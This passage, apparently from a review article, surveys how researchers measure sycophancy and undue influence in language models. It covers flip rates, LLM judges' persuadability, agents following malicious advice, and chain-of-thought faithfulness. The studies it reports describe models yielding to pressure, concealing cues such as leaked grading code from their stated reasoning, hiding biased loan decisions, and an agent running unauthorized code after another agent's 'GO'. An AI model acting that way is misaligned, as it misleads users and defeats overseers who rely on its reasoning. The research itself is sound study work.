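If the models behaved like this on every question, the flip rate would be 100% for the first and zero for the other two, even though the first two are equally sensitive to pressure and the third is the most sensitive. An answer flips only when the shift caused by pressure is larger than the original margin, so the flip rate depends on both the model's knowledge and its sensitivity to pressure. A developer could lower the rate by training the model on more facts, without making it less sensitive to pressure, but this would not protect the model on a new subject about which it has little knowledge.

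De Marez and colleagues applied the measure to 56 models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions on which a model favored the truth without pressure and had answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts. Adding an expert's endorsement of the false answer flipped 55% of answers. A random person's testimonial flipped 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority opinion 21%. When users expressed their own view, the share of answers that flipped rose from 17% if they were very unsure to 47% if they were very sure. Mentioning that the user was a professor or a child, without endorsing an answer, flipped fewer than 1%. This is strong evidence that the models responded to the suggested answer and not just to extra text or the user's status.

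Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced flips from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions, mainly by enlarging the original margins. The tuned models' margins also varied much more, so De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the spread of that model's own margins. After this adjustment, they detected no overall difference in sensitivity between tuned and untuned models. They note that training that makes a model less overconfident could also shrink the margin that protects it from pressure.

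An average margin can also mislead. Under bribery, instruction tuning moved the typical question much further from flipping, but the flip rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Tuning stopped 327 answers from flipping but caused 301 others to flip. The flip rate depends on how many questions have margins close to zero, so a report needs the distribution of margins as well as the average.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide, and it compares only two answers. It measures the model's preference just as the model would answer, so it suits models that answer immediately better than those that write out their reasoning first.

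### Two kinds of pressure, two rankings

Testers who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it the same question repeatedly and count the answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) did this with eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 trials. Their main test uses 240 short moral stories in which the narrator's action is either wrong or acceptable. Each trial shows the model a story, an answer it has already given and one line from the user, then asks for its verdict again. The control removes only the user's line.

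The control was necessary because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers to long arithmetic problems as much as 26% of the time without pressure.

Huang and Zhang compared two kinds of pressure, in which users either state the opposite opinion or dispute the answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points a fairly confident opinion and a mild challenge each added to the flip rates of four models.

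| | Opposite opinion | Challenge without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, different wordings of an opposing opinion ranked the models similarly (average correlation 0.82), as did different wordings of a challenge (0.88). But the average correlation between an opinion and a challenge was −0.01, so a company that picks the best model on one of these tests learns almost nothing about how it would do on the other.

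The choice of questions mattered here as it did in the loan example. Huang and Zhang first collected 21 answers to each story. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of those answers differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers were divided, compared with 25.5 overall. But the stories with unanimous answers contributed about half of the total effect for the three models most affected by opinions, because there were so many of them. An average over easy questions will therefore understate the effect on difficult ones.

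The answer format can also distort the result. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure made several of them more likely to say "no" whichever way the question was framed. This tendency looks like harsher moral judgment if a tester asks only whether the action was acceptable, and milder judgment if the tester asks only whether it was wrong. Huang and Zhang asked both questions and averaged the results, which removes only part of the bias. The rankings under the two kinds of pressure were also more alike with yes-or-no answers, with a correlation between 0.34 and 0.65.

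Moral stories have no agreed answer, so these figures show that models changed their answers, not that they made errors. Even when a correct answer exists, a flip rate counts a model that corrects itself the same way as one that gives in to pressure, so separating the two requires a different kind of measure.

### How people respond to the same influence

A flip rate of 30% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Human behavior is one possible comparison, since many organizations are considering models for work that people do now. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested models on a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player chooses among baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to see some of their contents. Some rounds include a nudge, such as a preselected basket, a suggestion, or a reduction in the points needed to reveal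 certain prizes.

The models generally responded more strongly to the nudges than people did. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the experiment covered fourteen models, with about 300 to 340 rounds for each type of nudge. People took the preselected basket about 88% of the time, while several models took it 99% to 100% of the time. When the game highlighted the less useful information, 57% of people followed the highlight, compared with 83% to 100% for most models. However, some models followed suggestions that came late in the game only 7% to 13% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

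Measuring the effect of a nudge also requires the rate without it. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with eight models, in which the nudge was a basket preselected by the game. People chose that basket in 88% of rounds when it was preselected and 51% when it wasn't, so the nudge added 37 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it added 66 points, from 33% to 99%. With the nudge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the basket in 89% to 91% of rounds, about as often as people.

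A strong response to a nudge isn't always a fault. The preselected basket held the most prizes, so it was often a good choice. In the 2025 experiment, four of the models that almost always accepted it earned about 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people and a maximum of about 183.6. These models would have scored badly if the preselected basket had been a poor choice, and only the misleading nudges test whether models follow bad suggestions. People are also an imperfect standard, since more than half of them followed the unhelpful highlight.

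These nudges come from the environment, not the user, so the threat model is different. A shop could place them on a web page to influence an agent that buys things for a customer. The MIT Media Lab has tested 17 such agents in more than 80,000 simulated shopping decisions, and reports that product order, prices, ratings and nudges all affected the agents far more than they affected people. Many of these factors, such as price, should affect a purchase. The game isolates undue influence better, but is less like the work an agent would do. None of the experiments with users who argue, insult or insist has a comparable human baseline, so it is unclear whether a human clerk would hold out longer than GPT-5.6 Terra against 25 turns of the same complaint.

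### Whether newer and larger models resist better

Larger models resist pressure better in some experiments and worse in others. In the tests by De Marez and colleagues, larger instruction-tuned models flipped less often, even on questions where they had started with similarly ranked margins. Instruction tuning reliably helped only above about 7 billion parameters, and some small models became much more vulnerable after it. But Huang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3 for robustness and the 72-billion version only 32.5. Both results can be true because De Marez and colleagues used a single statement and models of up to 32 billion parameters, while Huang and colleagues used repeated arguments and included models more than twice that size. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive training to be agreeable may have made the larger Qwen model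 give in more easily, though they didn't test this.

Comparing models from different companies reveals even less about the effect of size. GPT-5's accuracy fell far more under reality denial than that of any of the small Qwen3 models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not fall at all. Training and instructions seem to matter more than the number of parameters, but outsiders know little about how companies train their commercial models.

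Reasoning before answering gives some protection but adds cost. Cherep and colleagues found that recent reasoning models sometimes responded to nudges about as much as people did, but not consistently. Dolan reports an estimate that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much as running standard models. Tang and colleagues found no clear benefit from reasoning when they compared two versions of the small open model Olmo 3, one of which reasons before it answers. By turn 25, the reasoning version had collapsed on false assumptions 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the other version. On stereotypes the reasoning version did worse, at 62% compared with 44%.

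The late-2026 results show that some strong models still give in often. An opposing opinion shifted Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points but didn't move Claude Opus 5, even on the stories where Opus 5's own answers had varied. GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed on stereotypes within five turns, but it did in a fifth of conversations by turn 25. To find out whether a new version is an improvement, testers need to run the same test, and preferably several, on both the old and new versions. In Huang and Zhang's results, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when users merely challenged it, but much more when they stated the opposite opinion.

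## How can a measure tell undue influence from a good argument?

A language model that never changed its answers would have a flip rate of zero, the best possible result, but evidence could never correct its mistakes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a milder version of this problem in current models. They gave each model factual questions with a suggested answer that differed from its own. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When they came from a source the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted only 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 would do much better on a test of resistance to users, but partly because it rarely changes its answer, whatever the source of the suggestion.

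The matched comparison avoids this problem by adding something that doesn't change the merits of the case, such as a false claim about the branch manager. This method doesn't work for arguments, because an argument can be a good reason to change a decision.

### A judge who listens

Courts face the same problem with human judges. A judge must be open to persuasion, because one who decides before hearing a side can't give that side a fair hearing. But if a judge always agrees with the better advocate, the result depends on who can afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis measure how language models behave when they act as judges.

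They chose hard legal questions on which competent lawyers disagree. Their 15 cases are appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the central legal question, and for the other half it also saw a summary of the arguments made in the real case. Each advocate wrote five arguments for each side of each case under both conditions, which makes 300 per advocate and 1,200 in total.

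Twenty judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided the cases. In each trial a judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Chance determined which advocate argued for which side, so if the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define pairwise persuadability as the distance from that even split:

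*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, *p*₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

The judges' scores, averaged over all pairs of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of trials. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, and the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90%. All these effects were statistically significant.

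The score depends on the advocates as well as the judge, since any judge would look less persuadable if the advocates were equally good. It also can't fall below zero, so chance alone raises it. With 100 trials, a judge that flipped a coin would score about 0.04 on average.

### Independent judges and coin-flippers

Suttle and Lillis point out that a low score can come from a judge that forms its own view and sticks to it, or from one that can't follow the arguments and picks a winner at random. Both will give each advocate about half of the wins. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest models in the experiment, had the lowest average score.

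Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to separate these possibilities. In one, they reversed the order in which the judge read about the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A judge with a settled view would make the same decision again, while one choosing at random would change its decision half the time.

The other test had a judge and only one advocate. The judge first decided a case without any arguments and then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In one version the judge saw the argument in a new conversation, and in the other the conversation included its earlier decision.

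| Judge | Average persuadability | Changed when the order was reversed | Changed after one opposing argument | Changed when it also saw its earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
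| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.20 | 27% | 82% | 63% |

(The first column covers advocates who had not seen the original arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the other tests.)

The first four judges have almost the same average persuadability, but GPT-5 nano behaved very differently from the other three. It gave in to most single arguments, and when it read one on each side, it was poor at telling which was stronger. The two large models from Google and OpenAI rarely gave in to a single argument, so their low scores probably do reflect their own views.

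Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hard to persuade until the conversation included its earlier decision. It then changed its mind five times as often, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. A test with two opposing advocates would miss this weakness because the model would have no single user to agree with.

A tester can use the order test without knowing the right decision. The order of the arguments is not a legal reason, so a decision that depends on it is faulty whichever side deserved to win. However, the tester has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual decision 92% of the time. A model this consistent on every case would give different decisions in about 15% of pairs of runs, so the 11% in the table may be entirely ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual decision 97% of the time, which would produce different decisions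 in about 6% of pairs, so its 18% is harder to attribute to such variation.

### Legal content and rhetoric

Even a judge that follows the arguments may prefer one for a bad reason. A judge is right to favor GPT-5.1 for finding a legal point that GPT-4o overlooked, but not for writing more fluently.

Suttle and Lillis tried to distinguish these explanations using the summaries of the original arguments. Two advocates who have both read a summary know the same main legal points, so the gap between them should shrink if content matters. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

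They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side shown the summary. Across four judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, taking 51% to 68% of trials. Only one of the eight results was significant on its own. Legal content therefore seems to make some difference, but the experiment can't show how much of the persuasion it explains.

Most judges were also more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. Language models probably know more American law, so we would expect this difference if a judge needs legal knowledge to recognize the better argument. But there were only five cases from each country, and the American cases may have left more room for argument.

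A judge's preference for more or fewer arguments is harder to justify. When one advocate made more separate arguments than the other, the Qwen judges chose that advocate in 55% to 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 43% to 45%. A longer list may contain better points, but the Qwen judges and Gemini 3 Pro can't both be right about whether it indicates a stronger case.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance would produce. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The models apparently responded to something the graduates didn't value, but two people who disagree this often can't establish that the models were wrong.

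The score therefore measures persuadability, and manipulability could account for nearly all of it or very little. Nobody has measured senior lawyers or judges in the same way, so there is no human score for comparison. Suttle and Lillis consider the acceptable amount of persuadability to be a political question whose answer depends partly on how a justice system should treat people who are less able to argue their own case.

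### When the tester knows the answer

The problem is easier when questions have known answers, because a tester can argue for the truth as well as against it. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) argued with nine models for three turns on multiple-choice questions. They argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. On questions about professional subjects, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97% and corrected 99%.

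Subtracting the first percentage from the second gives a simple measure of how well a model discriminates. GPT-4o scores 34 points and Llama scores 2. A model that never changed its answer would score zero, as would one that always gave in, so a model can no longer score well by being stubborn.

Training can improve both a model's resistance to wrong answers and its acceptance of right ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer, some only from examples of accepting a right one, and others from an equal mix. The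 table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new questions.

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

A separate test that measured only resistance gave the opposite impression. In that test, the untrained model adopted false claims 61% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 15% after training only to resist. A company relying on this test would have chosen the resist-only model, which accepts 14% of valid corrections. The resist-only results varied widely between training runs, partly because some models learned to refuse to answer.

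Even balanced training doesn't necessarily teach a model to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when a smaller model with this training, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its answer. They could predict this with about 96% accuracy from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the alternative. Given those probabilities, neither the other speaker's confidence nor the truth of the alternative significantly helped predict a change. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it gave the higher probability, which works well for trivia but offers little protection on subjects where the model's knowledge is poor.

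### A right answer and a good reason

Whether a model's new answer is correct is also an imperfect test of whether it should have changed its mind, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it. A doctor's AI assistant that changes its diagnosis because of a faulty laboratory report has made an error, but it wasn't unreasonably easy to persuade.

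Testers can vary the support for a claim. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares messages that only express disagreement with messages that supply new evidence, such as a reference note. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that a model that learns to resist disagreement and accept evidence hasn't necessarily learned to judge reliability. It might accept anything that looks like a reference note, and an attacker could then put a false claim in one. The paper adds a third test, in which the model has to reject information in the same format from a source that the prompt describes as unreliable.

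Sycophancy may be hard to separate from justified changes of mind because models seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms for both. When Shapira and colleagues told models to resist mistaken users, the models also became less willing to accept reliable sources. The researchers then took two small models and disabled the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from other sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

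The trade-off isn't absolute, as balanced training already suggests. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies the parts of a prompt that contain pressure or evidence, then gives less attention to the pressure and more to the evidence. Across five models, the method reduced how often the models followed pressure by 18.8 percentage points compared with the best alternative. It also raised correct updating by 5.5 points when a prompt contained both a user's wrong claim and evidence for changing the answer.

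### Good and bad advice for agents

AI agents have to make similar judgments about advice from other agents. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI security test, one agent reasoned that it should not cause unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) use this incident to introduce a study of vigilance, the ability to use good information from others and reject bad information. They tested six models on 24 tasks. Each task was to find a safe download among infected websites, choose the best online offer without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that would repair a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the best choice and had secret instructions to either help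 or mislead.

Without advice, the agents completed about 71% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice reduced it to about 31%. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (best), the ratings averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. The models could often tell that an action was harmful but followed the advice anyway.

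Robinson and colleagues then built a "vigilance harness", software in which one part of the system chooses an action without seeing the advice. The agent then rates the adviser's choice and updates its trust in the adviser with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the two choices differ, the agent follows the adviser only when its trust exceeds an estimate of its own ability.

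This works well against bad advice but wastes most of the good advice.

| Share of tasks completed | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did about as well as they had without an adviser, whatever the advice. The formula helps explain why. Trust starts at 0.5, and with the experiment's settings, a first recommendation with a positive rating *v* raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4. At the average rating for good advice, 0.54, trust reaches only 0.57. An agent with an estimated ability of 0.7 would keep its own choice unless it rated the adviser's above about 0.89. In a task with a single decision, the adviser can't earn more trust through later recommendations.

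A lower estimate of the agent's ability would let more advice through, including bad advice. The right setting depends on how often advisers are malicious and how much harm a mistake does, and the experiment can't determine either of these elsewhere. The test also requires a known best action, and its figures for individual models are rough. For example, bad advice reduced Claude Opus 4.8's success in web navigation by 75 points, but that figure is based on only four tasks.

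### When nobody knows the answer

Many decisions have no answer key. One alternative is to check whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this for moral judgments, predictions of how conversations would end, and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures. They asked each model how likely an outcome *X* was, how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true or false, and how likely *X* was given *E*. According to Bayes' rule, the last estimate should be

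P(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*) P(not *X*)].

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying. It then receives evidence that the applicant has held the same job for two years, which it estimates is true of 60% of people who repay and 30% of those who don't. The new estimate should be 0.42/(0.42 + 0.09), or about 82%. If the estimate is 93% after the user adds "I believe this applicant will repay", it is 11 percentage points higher than the model's own probabilities support.

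A user's opinion may be evidence, so Atwell and colleagues also attributed the same opinion to a third person. If the model gives an 85% chance of repayment when "Maria" believes the applicant will repay and 93% when the user does, the difference is the user's extra influence. They measure it as a change in log-odds, which here is 0.85 because the odds rise from about 5.7 to 13.3. Across the six models they report, the average increase ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

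Sycophancy can also make a model look more rational. If the lender's model had estimated only 74% after learning about the job, the user's opinion might raise its estimate to 82%, the correct figure by Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues found that the user's opinion usually increased the error of models that had overreacted to evidence and reduced the error of those that had underreacted. A tester who looks only at the final error could mistake sycophancy for good reasoning.

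Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent estimates. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the influence of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to use this method, but consistency is a weak standard. A model could be perfectly consistent and still be sure that people with long surnames never repay loans. The results also depend on how the tester obtains the probabilities. The total effect of a user's opinion on Mistral 7B was 0.64 when Atwell and colleagues asked for a single estimate and 0.17 when they sampled five.

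Another approach is to remove the arguments from the prompts. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 claims in which users sounded more or less convinced but offered no new evidence. Other language models estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's. If a model scores 20, a user whose confidence rises from 50% to 90% would move the model's from 50% to about 61%.

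In ordinary conversation, scores for the leading models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing something based on it, Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and the highest score was 70. Botas and colleagues included only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so a good assistant should have questioned it.

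The score doesn't require anyone to know whether the claims are true, but someone has to make sure the prompts contain no evidence. It also can't identify a stubborn model, because a model that ignored all evidence would also score zero. The rankings barely depended on which of two models had written the prompts, but the scores differed by 8 to 22 points, which is a lot when the leading models span only 28.

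A tester can include evidence in a test without deciding who is right about the underlying question. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a prompt might contain a text that supports one conclusion about universal basic income, while a user who claims to be a Nobel laureate in economics insists on the opposite. The model should follow the text. The tester only needs to know which conclusion the text supports, although in real use a model would also have to consider whether the text was reliable.

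These methods work best when one side offers clear evidence and the other offers none. They don't show how much weight a model should give to a plausible argument or to a user's unverified claim to be a doctor. Shapira and colleagues leave that question open because the answer depends on the model's role and what is at stake. A lender could answer much of it in advance by listing which statements from applicants can change a decision and what proof each requires. A court is less able to do this because a lawyer may make a good argument that nobody has thought of before.

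## Do a language model's stated reasons show that it was manipulated?

A lender that has listed which statements may change a decision still has to find out which ones did. With a three-line decision tree, anyone can work this out from the rule. A language model has no short rule to publish, so the case for transparency depends instead on the reasons it gives for each decision. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the research papers it examined, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI, treated this text as a way to interpret the model.

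Manipulation would be much easier to measure if a model's stated reasons were reliable. Suppose a model approves a loan after the applicant falsely claims that the branch manager has agreed to it. A matched comparison requires a second run without the claim, but one run is enough if the manager's agreement appears in the model's reasoning. The lender can also search its old files for similar cases. The reasons might also show whether a model changed its answer because of new evidence or because the user insisted, which a flip rate can't show. But this works only if the pressure appears in the reasoning whenever it changed the answer.

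### Counting disclosures

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The result is the disclosure rate, which researchers usually call "faithfulness":

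disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all answers that changed to the cued option.

Suppose a tester adds a cue to 1,000 questions, 200 answers change to the cued option, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 120 of them. The disclosure rate is 60%. The other 80 answers changed silently, which is 8% of all the questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, calculate this second figure as

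silent changes = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate).

A second model might follow the cue on only 40 questions and mention it in four of them. Its disclosure rate is 10%, but only 3.6% of its answers changed without the cue being mentioned. Its explanations are worse evidence than the first model's, but it follows the cue without saying so less often, so a tester should report both figures.

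Some answers would have changed without any cue. If 20 of the first model's 200 answers would have switched to C anyway, the model had no influence to disclose in those 20 explanations, and the true disclosure rate could be as high as 120 out of 180, or 67%. This matters most when the cue points to the right answer. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (Redwood Research, 2026) found that simply repeating questions Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly led it to answer them correctly about 31% of the time.

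### What models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team put hints into prompts, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the right option. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of cue to questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded the models for exploiting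 a cue, they used it more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Five written cues changed 10,276 answers, and the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

These figures come from a strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether each answer depended on the cue. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applies a looser method to the same answers. This method counts any recognizable reference to the cue as a disclosure, and three other models vote on the remaining cases.

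| Cue | Strict judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

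Models mention the professor more than any other cue when disclosure is measured by the looser method, but the strict judge's figures suggest that they leave out social pressure and are more open about cheating. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, only the looser method found a disclosure, while in two cases only the strict judge did. Many of the 883 explanations probably name the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A lender could use such mentions to decide which files to check again, but they don't show that the model gave its real reasons.

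The judging method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by the looser method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the strict one, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% by the looser method and 74.8% by the strict one. Both scores are far above the 39% Anthropic found for it, although Young's cues were also more explicit.

Users often see only a model's final answer, which reveals much less than its reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

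One of Redwood's examples shows that a model's explanation of its answer can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose how to respond to a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who refused insulin. The prompt contained what looked like leaked grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a legal guardian. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the code several times but ultimately favored option C, respecting the refusal. It then answered B and justified this by the patient's isolation and the hospital's liability, without mentioning the code.

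### Results for the newest models

In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several Claude models that these tests no longer worked well because newer models rarely followed the cues. Redwood disputes this, having tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some cues to wrong answers. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues more than most models did and rarely disclosed them, whereas the older GPT-5 disclosed them fairly often.

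However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention a cue that the summary omits. Here too, the results depended on which model judged the texts. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer disclosures than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 texts, and its figure was close to the one Anthropic had published.

Where an AI agent finds signs of the user's views also affects whether its reasoning discloses their influence. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with signs of the user's views. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool had fetched, such as emails or browsing history. When the signs came through a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write in their reasoning that they had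 decided to suit the user. Answers that matched the user's views without such a statement were 3 to 21 percentage points more common.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each question was asked twice, with opposing user preferences, so a model that always took a side and ignored the user would match half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%, although Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

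Instructions did little to help. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of them mainly because silent matches became more common with messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had no reliable effect.

### When pressure changes the reasoning

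User pressure can change the reasoning that leads to a model's answer, even if that reasoning never mentions the pressure. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on questions about images while a user insisted on a wrong answer. They then gave each model its own reasoning from before the user interfered and let it answer again. On math problems with diagrams, this corrected 79.2% of the answers that had changed, so the altered reasoning was causing most of those errors. A search for references to the user could miss this effect, so a tester has to compare the reasoning with and without pressure.

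Loan decisions are especially easy to justify either way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. Another model suggested factors that might influence the decisions, and software created pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two applications received different decisions.

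In one pair of applications tested by Arcuschin and colleagues, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because the debts were too high for the income, and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that differed within a pair. Arcuschin and colleagues also found undisclosed effects of English proficiency and formal writing, which applicants can change by getting help with a letter.

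Models can argue for contradictory answers even without a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time.

It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of a solution to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice decided to check its work for a mistake, and the two steps looked almost identical. The first made no difference, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the precision of the measurements would have allowed.

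### When a task requires written reasoning

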